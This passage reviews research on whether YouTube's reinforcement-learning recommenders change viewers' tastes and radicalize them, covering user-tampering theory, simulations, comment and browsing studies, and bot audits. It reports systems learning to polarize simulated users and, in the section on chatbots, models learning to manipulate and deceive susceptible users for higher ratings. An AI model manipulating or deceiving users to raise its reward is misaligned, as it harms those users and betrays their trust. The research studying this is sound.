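3. Some of these changes raise the reward.
4. Training leads the system to bring such changes about.

If all four are true, the system will change people's tastes as a means to more reward, even if no engineer intended it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering and represent it as a chain of causes:

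recommendation → viewer's interests → later behaviour → reward

They define tampering as "learnable" if the system can affect a viewer's interests and would gain reward by doing so, which corresponds to the first three claims. A system "exploits" tampering only if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests.

The definition of learnable tampering is broad. It covers both welcome and harmful changes to preferences, opinions and beliefs. A recommender meets it if it can introduce our viewer to pottery, which she comes to love and watches for hours.

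### How far ahead the two algorithms look

Suppose a video gives a viewer a new taste that adds two minutes to her viewing every day for a year, starting the same evening, for a total of 730 minutes. REINFORCE adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it would credit the video with about 2 of those minutes. SlateQ counts rewards further into the future. If a reward one day later counts for 90 percent of its value, SlateQ would credit the video with at most 20 minutes, and less if the trajectory ends after a few days. REINFORCE would therefore rate this video below one that merely keeps her watching for five more minutes that evening, while SlateQ would rate it higher.

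REINFORCE's reward therefore favours changes in viewers that increase it quickly, such as a craving for the next episode. A gradual change in someone's politics would add almost nothing to the reward within a single evening. The engineers also dropped the part of the importance weight that tracks how often the new policy brings viewers into a given state. Chen described leading viewers to a different state, but the training rule doesn't adjust for how many more of them the new policy would lead there.

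SlateQ more directly rewards changing viewers, because a video's long-term value includes the value of the state the viewer is likely to be in after watching it. If a video tends to turn people into heavier viewers, its score rises whether or not they welcome the change.

Ie and colleagues wanted to study how their methods "learn to influence user interests", so they simulated users whose tastes change. Each user's interest in a topic runs from −1 to 1. At 0.5, consuming an item on that topic has a 75% chance of raising the interest by 0.075 and a 25% chance of lowering it by the same amount. Ie and colleagues had benign influence in mind, because steering users toward topics with better items made sessions longer. Average item quality rose from −0.54 with the myopic recommender to −0.31 with the best version of SlateQ, but the results don't separate the effect of changed interests from that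 of picking better items.

### What repeated retraining adds

REINFORCE learns from evenings when older systems chose most of the later videos, so a new taste earns credit only if those systems happened to feed it. In an invented example, a pottery video holds viewers for 5 minutes and leaves one in five wanting more. Those viewers would watch another 25 minutes that evening if YouTube offered them more pottery. If it does so on a share *f* of evenings, the average return in the log is

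5 + 0.2 × 25 × f = 5 + 5f

A cooking video that earns 7 minutes and leads nowhere looks better as long as *f* is below 0.4.

| Source of the logs | *f* | Return on the pottery video | Return on the cooking video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original systems | 0.1 | 5.5 | 7 |
| After one round of retraining | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 9.5 | 7 |

The first retrained model would still recommend the cooking video as an opener. But it would also learn that people who have just watched a pottery video respond well to another, and would offer one more often. As long as some viewers still get the first pottery video, the next logs show a higher return for it, and the model after that starts recommending it, so no single round of training has to plan the whole sequence.

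Ie and colleagues note that SlateQ will reach the optimal values by repeatedly training, recommending and collecting new data, given enough exploration and some standard assumptions. REINFORCE has no comparable guarantee because much of its data comes from recommenders outside the team's control. But its training data was less than a day old in the live tests, so it could go through many rounds of training and data collection in a year.

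Both algorithms therefore had some reason to change viewers' tastes, although REINFORCE's was mostly limited to changes that increase the reward the same evening. We can't tell from the logs whether the pottery video created a taste or uncovered an existing one, because the viewing time and the reward are the same in both cases.

### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a reinforcement-learning program would exploit this kind of opportunity if it were large. Their program makes 30 successive recommendations to a simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on the left-wing source and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75 percent chance. The researchers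 based this rule on studies of social media users who became more polarized after exposure to opposing views.

With left-wing users, the trained program went through three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
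- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to users who had become more eager to click on them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and served centrists what they liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user the program had not been trained on.

The program gained surprisingly little by polarizing people. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten turns, then stuck with whichever source had got the most clicks per recommendation, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the crude rule also polarized people by accident, since about a third of its random picks for a partisan user came from the opposing side. A cleaner comparison, following their own definition, would retrain the program in a world where articles don't polarize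 anyone.

The experiment also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. It therefore shows that manipulation earns more reward in this small world, but not that an approximate method choosing among millions of videos would learn to manipulate.

### Are predictable viewers worth more?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the charge in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because predictable people are easier to please. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

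A system that can show only one video does better when viewers are predictable. Suppose one viewer wants cooking on half of her evenings and tennis on the others, and the system can't tell which she wants on a given evening. It satisfies her half the time, while it always satisfies a viewer who only wants cooking. With room for two videos, it can offer both and satisfy both viewers every time. The incentive to make viewers more predictable is therefore much weaker on YouTube's homepage, which shows many videos at once, than in autoplay, which plays one.

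In an April 2021 online forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so the gains would be lost in the noise, and that they would be small compared with the gains from showing people what they already like. zdgroff also distinguished changing someone's preferences from giving her information. A viewer who discovers a new channel may watch a lot of it even though her preferences haven't changed.

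The point about noise is weaker than it looks at YouTube's scale. If the standard deviation of viewing time between people is 40 minutes an evening, an experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an average effect of 2 minutes, by a standard calculation. YouTube has far more viewers than that. The comparison with existing tastes is more persuasive. In the political feed, the program spent a quarter of each session on articles that users mostly ignored, and a real recommender that did so would risk losing its users.

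The algorithm has the same incentive whether it gives viewers new information or changes their preferences, because both lead to the same extra viewing. The distinction does matter for whether a viewer has reason to object.

The larger problem for Russell's claim is the lack of measurements. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues acknowledged in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

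### Changing tastes without a reason to

Russell's example was an algorithm that maximizes clicks, and such algorithms are usually myopic. When a myopic recommender chooses a video, its objective doesn't count the video's effect on the viewer's tastes, but the recommender can still change those tastes. If a viewer slightly prefers cooking to tennis, it shows her more cooking videos, she grows fonder of cooking, and it then shows her even more.

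*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes such side effects from changes that a system makes because they improve its performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news service might change its readers' interests, or drive moderate readers away until only partisans are left. An incentive to do this can exist but remain "hidden", meaning that the algorithm behaves as if it weren't there. One way to hide the incentive is to train the algorithm on a myopic objective.

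They tested how well this works with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. A program that maximizes only the present reward should therefore defect. REINFORCE with γ set to zero did so almost every time.

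The programs often learned to cooperate once the researchers added population-based training with large populations. This method runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still trained only on immediate reward, but copies that had recently cooperated scored better, so the method kept them.

Even without this selection, Q-learning with γ set to zero failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in those three. It usually repeated its previous move, so it wrongly attributed the benefit of the last cooperation to the current one. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

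In the same paper, a simulated news recommender learned to predict which articles people would click on. Each article it promoted increased readers' interest in the topic, and readers came back more often if they liked the top story. Selection among 20 copies of the recommender made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was expected because Krueger and colleagues had built it into the simulation, but selection increased it only among copies whose predictions were more than 60 percent accurate.

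The researchers also tried moving the copies between separate groups of readers, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

YouTube's A/B tests are a slow form of the same selection process, because engineers keep the versions that raise viewing over several days. A version that happens to change users' tastes so that they watch more is more likely to be kept, even if the model itself is myopic. This pressure is probably weak, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection had the strongest effect with large populations and short intervals, while YouTube's tests take days. The language-model agents that now propose changes to YouTube's ranker could strengthen it by increasing the number of versions tested.

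### Tastes change anyway

Suppose a viewer starts watching pottery videos. YouTube may have given her the idea, or a friend may have taken her to a class. To judge the recommender's influence, researchers need to know what she would have wanted without it.

Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on people's past choices, then using it to simulate how their tastes would develop under different recommenders. To approximate having no recommender, they use one that picks items at random, and they call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts".

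The test used simulated users whose tastes are positions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Based on a theory from economics, the simulated users partly adopt whatever tastes they expect the feed to serve well.

The table gives the total value of the chosen items, judged by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The penalized versions were trained to do well on all three measures.

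| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning achieved 31 percent more engagement than the myopic recommender by drawing nearly everyone's tastes to the same region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing were worthless by the standard of their initial tastes. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but not as far. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

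The penalty largely prevented these shifts, but engagement fell by 30 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would be large at YouTube, where the biggest gain in viewing time in the REINFORCE tests was 0.85 percent. The size of the trade-off comes from a simulation, however. The researchers deliberately designed it so that reinforcement learning could gain by changing what people want and would do so.

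Neither initial tastes nor random recommendations provide a neutral standard of comparison. Judging a recommender by people's initial tastes penalizes it when those people learn something. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord and is poorly served by a system relying on an outdated model of her. Random recommendations also influence viewers, and a real viewer who got only random videos would soon close YouTube.

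Research on real platforms has a similar problem with definitions. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (*From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops*, 2023) describe the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed. They say nearly every paper defines these terms differently and reaches different conclusions.

Google could measure some of this directly. In its 2021 test of the reward for new interests, people in the treatment group explored more topics. Their tastes may have broadened, or they may simply have watched the wider range of videos the recommender offered. To find out, engineers could put both groups back on the same recommender and check whether the difference lasts. Running the same test on REINFORCE and a myopic version of it would show whether optimizing for future rewards changes people more. Google has published no such test, so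 the argument that YouTube's recommender changed tastes because doing so increased its reward still rests on the algorithms' design and on simulated users.

### From recommenders to chatbots

Krueger and colleagues pointed out that the same problem can arise whenever a system is trained on human feedback, since one way to earn better feedback is to make people easier to satisfy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get higher ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

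## Did recommendations radicalize viewers? The charge and the tracking studies

Critics accused YouTube of radicalizing people months before Google published the REINFORCE paper. The accusation combines four claims:

- YouTube recommends extreme videos.
- The recommendations become more extreme as a viewer follows one after another.
- Viewers watch the extreme videos that YouTube recommends.
- Watching them changes what viewers believe.

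Some of these claims can be true while others are false. YouTube might recommend extreme videos that almost everyone ignores, or people might watch such videos because they already agree with them. Caleb Cain's story in The New York Times includes all four, but one person's experience can't show how common such cases are.

### The charge, and a rival explanation

In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Tufekci argued that the algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to material more extreme than what they started with.

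Tufekci cited work by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. According to *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, in the newsletter Noahpinion, Chaslot wrote a program with no viewing history that searched YouTube for "Trump" or "Clinton" and collected the recommendations that followed. The recommendations tended to favour whichever candidate the program had searched for. That is evidence of one-sided recommendations, which need not be extreme, and it doesn't show whether people watch the videos or believe them.

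Rebecca Lewis, a communication researcher, gave a different account that September, describing an "Alternative Influence Network" of mostly right-leaning creators who appear on each other's shows. According to *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022), these appearances encourage fans to become invested in both the ideas and the personalities. For example, the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a Rogan fan could get to Spencer by following the guests.

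The two explanations can work together. Once creators share an audience, YouTube's candidate generators have reason to recommend one creator to another's fans.

### YouTube's response

YouTube disputes that its recommendations are the main route to such videos. In his 2021 blog post, Goodrow wrote that borderline content "gets most of its views from other platforms that link to YouTube". YouTube calls videos "borderline" when they come close to breaking its rules.

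In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos containing borderline content or harmful misinformation. That June it claimed that watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by 50 percent, and in December it claimed a 70 percent fall for recommendations from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* points out that there is little public evidence to support the company's claims.

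The 70 percent figure also covers only viewing that comes from recommendations of channels people don't subscribe to. If people watch 100 hours of borderline videos, and 20 of those hours come from such recommendations, a 70 percent cut removes 14 hours and leaves 86. If someone subscribed to a channel in 2018 because YouTube recommended it, their viewing of that channel doesn't count towards the figure.

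Outside evidence supports at least the direction of the change. Chaslot helped write *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), which simulated a user following recommendations. Problematic videos were still reachable, but they became less common among the recommendations, according to a summary by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. (This is a different group from the Google engineers behind REINFORCE.)

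### Commenters who moved to the far right

Viewing histories are private, but comments are public. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used 72 million comments to follow people between groups of channels. They sorted 281 channels into three communities:

- The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, without necessarily endorsing extreme views.
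- The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them.
- The "Alt-right" openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate.

They also collected comments from 68 media channels for comparison.

The researchers picked out 1.25 million people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017. Among those they could still follow in 2018, about 12 percent, or a little over 60,000 people, commented on at least one Alt-right video, most of them only once or twice. The figure for people who had commented only on the media channels was under 5 percent. The 60,000 were about 5 percent of the original 1.25 million.

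The movement looks much larger as a share of the Alt-right's commenters. About 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on videos from the two milder communities. The Alt-right's audience was small, so a small share of the milder communities' much larger audience could make up a large part of it.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, objected that few viewers comment and that those who do may not agree with the video. The most popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only about 10,000 comments. The second objection is weaker, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video.

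The choice of media channels is a bigger problem. They included GQ, Glamour and Cosmopolitan, whose commenters may have had little interest in politics, whereas people who argue about politics online may try more political channels over time whatever YouTube recommends. The comments are good evidence that some people moved towards the far right, but they don't show how those people found the videos.

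Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in. They then simulated a viewer who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations at random. The viewer came across an Alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time when following the related channels listed on creators' pages.

For ordinary video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05 percent. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation left out recommendations that led outside the channels in the study, which made up more than 75 percent of the total.

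The results also depend on how researchers label channels. Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video started Cain's journey, counts as Alt-lite in this study but as extremist in the one by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues.

### The dispute over logged-out recommendations

Ledwich and Zaitsev reached a conclusion far more favourable to YouTube. They labelled 816 political channels, collected the recommendations YouTube gave an anonymous account, and estimated how many times viewers of each type of channel would see recommendations for each of the other types.

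Recommendations mostly led towards mainstream outlets. On centrist and left-leaning mainstream channels, 51 percent of recommendations pointed to channels in the same category, 18 percent to partisan left channels and 11 percent to partisan right ones. White-identity and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

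In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann replied that the data describe only people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to use very different criteria for anonymous and logged-in users. But the same criteria produce different recommendations when the inputs differ, and a viewer's history is one of the main inputs in every YouTube system described so far. Ledwich and Zaitsev also acknowledged that recommendations became more specific with each video watched.

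McCann's objection is right, and it applies equally to the simulated viewers of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Logged-out data can show what YouTube recommends to a newcomer who opens an extreme video, but the charge is about someone who has already watched fifty of them.

### Did the audience already exist?

Munger and Phillips argue that researchers have focused too much on the algorithm and too little on why people make and watch these videos. On the supply side, one person with a laptop can make an hour of video in an hour. Fans can pay creators directly, through donations during live broadcasts or monthly subscriptions on other sites. Peterson earned more than $33,000 a month this way before closing his account on the funding site Patreon.

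On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to people who were lonely, out of work or distrustful of the mainstream media. Some may have held far-right views before anyone made videos for them. When the videos appeared, these people could switch to something that suited them better without having been converted. Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied in a blog post that Munger and Phillips had touched on "a key issue".

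Their main empirical finding is that viewership of the extreme right had been falling since mid-2017, a year and a half before YouTube announced its change to borderline recommendations. REINFORCE probably went live between early 2017 and late 2018, so this decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that it sent ever more viewers to the far right.

View counts can't show whether people sought out the videos or YouTube steered them there, as Munger and Phillips acknowledge. Total views could also fall despite a steady flow of new recruits if enough existing viewers were leaving.

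### Four years of browsing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used data closer to what is needed to test whether recommendations radicalized viewers. The audience-measurement company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing, on YouTube and elsewhere, of 309,813 Americans who used YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019.

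Far-right videos accounted for 0.17 percent of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30 percent in 2019. About 0.05 percent of users watched mainly far-right political videos, and that group shrank slightly after late 2016. The shrinking group partly fits the decline Munger and Phillips reported, since fewer people could have been watching for longer. Even so, the researchers estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month.

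They also checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video.

| Previous page | Share of far-right views |
|---|---|
| A website outside YouTube | 41% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% |
| A search page | 6% |
| A YouTube channel or user page | 7% |
| Other YouTube pages | 2% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasize that most views did not come from another video. But YouTube also recommends videos on its homepage, so recommendations could account for as many as 44 percent of the views. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the method could attribute a video that autoplayed in a background tab to an outside website. Viewers didn't reach far-right videos from other videos unusually often, since 40 percent of views of left-leaning videos came that way.

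Another test was whether viewers moved towards the far right within a single session. If recommendations gradually led them there, far-right videos should be more common towards the end of long sessions. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. They were also less common in longer sessions.

This test is particularly relevant to REINFORCE because its reward covered only the next 4 to 10 hours. If the model had learned to keep people watching by moving them towards the far right within an evening, the opposite pattern should have appeared. An average over hundreds of thousands of people could still hide this effect in a small group, and a change over many months would not appear within a single session.

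The researchers also compared viewing from month to month. Each month, about 2 percent of people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive social movements, switched to mainly watching far-right ones, while 6 percent of the far-right group went the other way. These percentages don't by themselves rule out a gateway to the far right, because the groups differ in size. If the anti-woke group were three times as large, equal numbers of people would be moving in each direction.

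People who watched far-right videos were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. This suggests that many had an interest in the material that wasn't limited to YouTube, but it doesn't show where that interest came from.

The main weakness is that the browsing records don't include the recommendations people saw and ignored. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) later used automated accounts to separate the system's influence from users' choices. The panel also left out phones, where people do much of their viewing.

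### What people saw on their own screens

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected the recommendation data missing from the browsing records. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used lists compiled by experts to identify "extremist" channels and milder "alternative" ones.

Only 15 percent of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels.

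YouTube did recommend extreme videos, but mostly to people who already watched such videos. Of the recommendations shown beside alternative videos, 48 percent were for other alternative videos. Recommendations for alternative or extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news and ordinary videos.

The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", which they defined by four conditions. Each row in the table adds a condition to those above it.

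| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants reached an extremist video in a way that met all four conditions. This is the best direct evidence that few people in late 2020 followed recommendations to unfamiliar extreme material. Still, 3 percent of participants in a few months is not negligible on a site as large as YouTube, and the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

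The last two conditions make the definition strict. They exclude most visits in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel, because the person already subscribed to that channel or a similar one. Some of those people may have subscribed years earlier because of a recommendation. The definition also barely addresses autoplay. By default, YouTube plays the top recommendation when a video ends, according to an ADL report on extremist content, so a viewer can follow a recommendation without choosing it.

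Earlier attitudes strongly predicted viewing. Many participants had answered questions about sexism and race in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score, and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The survey came before the viewing measured in the study, but participants may have already encountered such videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube could have increased some people's resentment before 2018.

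About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, which fits Goodrow's statement about borderline content. Better recommendations would therefore solve only part of the problem. Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, argues that YouTube still hosts a huge amount of dangerous material that spreads through other social networks and messaging apps, especially in languages other than English.

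### Two studies from 2026

*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) addresses McCann's objection by using real accounts. In autumn 2020, the researchers asked 1,639 Americans to log in to YouTube, open an assigned video and follow a series of recommendations. Some participants chose freely, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

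The political leaning of the current video strongly predicted what YouTube recommended next, and the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. As people continued, the range of political views in their recommendations narrowed. The recommendations drifted towards moderately conservative videos for Democrats and Republicans alike, but they didn't become steadily more extreme. Republicans saw more conservative recommendations than other people only when participants could choose what to click.

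These results contradict the claim that chains of recommendations typically become more extreme, at least within one sitting in 2020. They also show that a system can narrow what people see without pushing them to an extreme.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) studies beliefs. The researchers surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories in between. The survey asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their views on subjects such as abortion and immigration. Each person answered about two subjects, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more.

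After excluding people with little recorded viewing, the researchers compared 52 people who had become substantially more extreme with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language about grievances.

The difference is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The significance tests treat thousands of random draws from the viewing histories as independent, but all the draws for the first group come from the same 52 people. Choosing the larger of two changes also makes some people look more extreme just because their answers vary between surveys.

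Angry language in the first group's viewing fell by roughly 30 percent between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11 percent in the other group. These changes don't fit a simple pattern of escalation either.

Chandio and Nithyanand also found that the channels most popular with the first group used 40 percent more angry language than channels the group watched less intensively. But 70 percent of the most popular channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34 percent of the others. The difference between news and entertainment may explain part of the gap. The study has no data on what YouTube recommended, so even a solid link between viewing and beliefs would not show that the recommender was responsible.

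### Why the dates matter

None of these studies has all the records needed to judge whether the system that critics attacked in 2018 radicalized viewers: what YouTube recommended to particular people at the time, what those people watched next and how their views changed.

| Study | Evidence about viewers | Recommendations recorded | Claims it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments, 2006–2018 | Logged out, 2019 | Extreme videos recommended; chains grow more extreme |
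| Ledwich and Zaitsev | None on individuals | Logged out, 2019 | Extreme videos recommended; chains grow more extreme |
| Munger and Phillips | Total views of channels | None | None directly |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Desktop browsing, 2016–2019 | None | Viewers follow, indirectly; chains grow more extreme, indirectly |
| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | Desktop browsing, 2020 | On participants' screens, 2020 | Extreme videos recommended; chains grow more extreme; viewers follow |
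| Brown and colleagues | Assigned task, 2020 | Logged in, 2020 | Extreme videos recommended; chains grow more extreme |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | Viewing and surveys, 2021–2022 | None | Beliefs change, but not whether recommendations caused it |

The studies that recorded personal recommendations began more than a year after YouTube's 2019 change. Their reassuring results could mean that the change worked or that the problem had never been widespread. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the people most open to such videos had already found them and subscribed. Outsiders can't now collect the personal recommendations that viewers received before the studies began.

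By claiming that watch time from borderline recommendations fell by half, YouTube implicitly confirmed that it had recommended such videos and that viewers had watched them. But without a starting figure in hours, no one outside the company can tell how many people that involved.

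## Experiments that separate the algorithm from the viewer's choice

A viewer who clicks on a recommended video might have found it anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat. Simply counting clicks would credit the recommender with that page view, even if the shopper was about to search for a hat. By such counts, recommenders account for 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity, which is probably an overestimate.

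The figures on far-right viewing have the same problem. To blame YouTube's recommendations for what someone watched, researchers need to know what that person would have watched without them, and browsing records show only what people clicked on.

Automated accounts, or bots, have the opposite weakness. A bot that follows every recommendation shows where recommendations lead, but not what a person would have watched without them. Suppose a bot watches 20 videos this way and 6 are far-right. Its log doesn't show whether the recommender makes the viewing of the person it imitates more extreme or milder. Her viewing becomes more extreme if she would have chosen 2 far-right videos on her own, and milder if she would have chosen 10.

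### A hundred thousand trained accounts

Early audits used accounts with no viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 bots political viewing histories. Each bot watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each bot's homepage and had it follow the "Up Next" recommendations for 20 steps from a starting video.

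They estimated each video's slant from the people who shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L count how often those people follow well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts. If R is 45 and L is 5, the slant is 0.8, which falls in the very-right category (0.6 and above).

The homepage largely matched the training. The table covers only the first recommendation on the page.

| Bot's training | Same category | Same side, including milder videos | Opposite side |
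|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 58.0% | 77% | 16.2% |
| Very right | 65.5% | 81.7% | 8.3% |

Following "Up Next" did little to make the videos more extreme. Over 20 steps, the average slant of same-side videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left bots and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones. The share of very-right videos shown to the very-right bots was 70 percent higher than at the start after one step but 37 percent higher at the end, so it did not rise steadily.

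Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against existing lists of "problematic" channels. These channels made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, then became less common. Because each bot followed a long trail of recommendations, 36 percent of the bots encountered at least one such channel. The lists are broad, however, and include QAnon and white-identity channels as well as "Intellectual Dark Web" podcasters, socialists and religious conservatives.

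The researchers see signs of a right-wing bias, partly because bots trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video got mostly right-leaning homepages. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, using bots that imitated six political types. Because the two audits are from the same year and conflict, neither claim about an overall lean is secure.

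Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. Few people watch 100 political videos in a row and then accept every suggestion. The audit shows that YouTube responds strongly to a partisan history, but it can't show whether a partisan viewer would have watched anything milder if she had chosen videos without recommendations.

### One pair of bots, step by step

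Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed "counterfactual bots" to make this comparison. They started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and divided the YouTube viewing of the 4,583 most suitable people into histories of 120 videos. Only 144 histories, from 90 people, showed heavy far-right viewing. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 93 of these histories and 32 centrist ones.

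For each of the 17 histories with the most far-right viewing, two bots log in to separate Google accounts whose histories the researchers have cleared. Both bots play the first 60 videos in that person's history in the same order, each for half as long as the person watched it, up to 10 minutes. YouTube then has the same viewing history for both accounts.

Then they part ways. The first bot plays the next 60 videos that the person really watched. The second ignores them and clicks the top recommendation beside the video 60 times. Every video gets its channel's partisan score, with 0 as the centre and anything above 0.16 as far right. Suppose the first bot's 60 videos average 0.20 and the second's average 0.08. (These two figures are invented.) Earlier viewing can't explain the gap, because both accounts had the same history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute it to the person:

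preference = what the person watched − what the recommender alone would supply

Here the value is 0.12, so the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have. A negative number would mean the recommender was pulling her towards the right.

Two more bots ran alongside this pair, one picking at random from the sidebar and the other from the homepage. Because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations, the researchers planned three runs for each person and completed 2.6 on average.

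For centrist viewers, what the bots watched hardly differed. For far-right viewers, all three recommendation-following bots ended up watching more moderate videos than the person had, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right viewing. In a regression, 20 more far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap for the "Up Next" bot by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation in partisan scores. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar recommendations. Subscribing the bots to the person's three favourite channels changed little, and a separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

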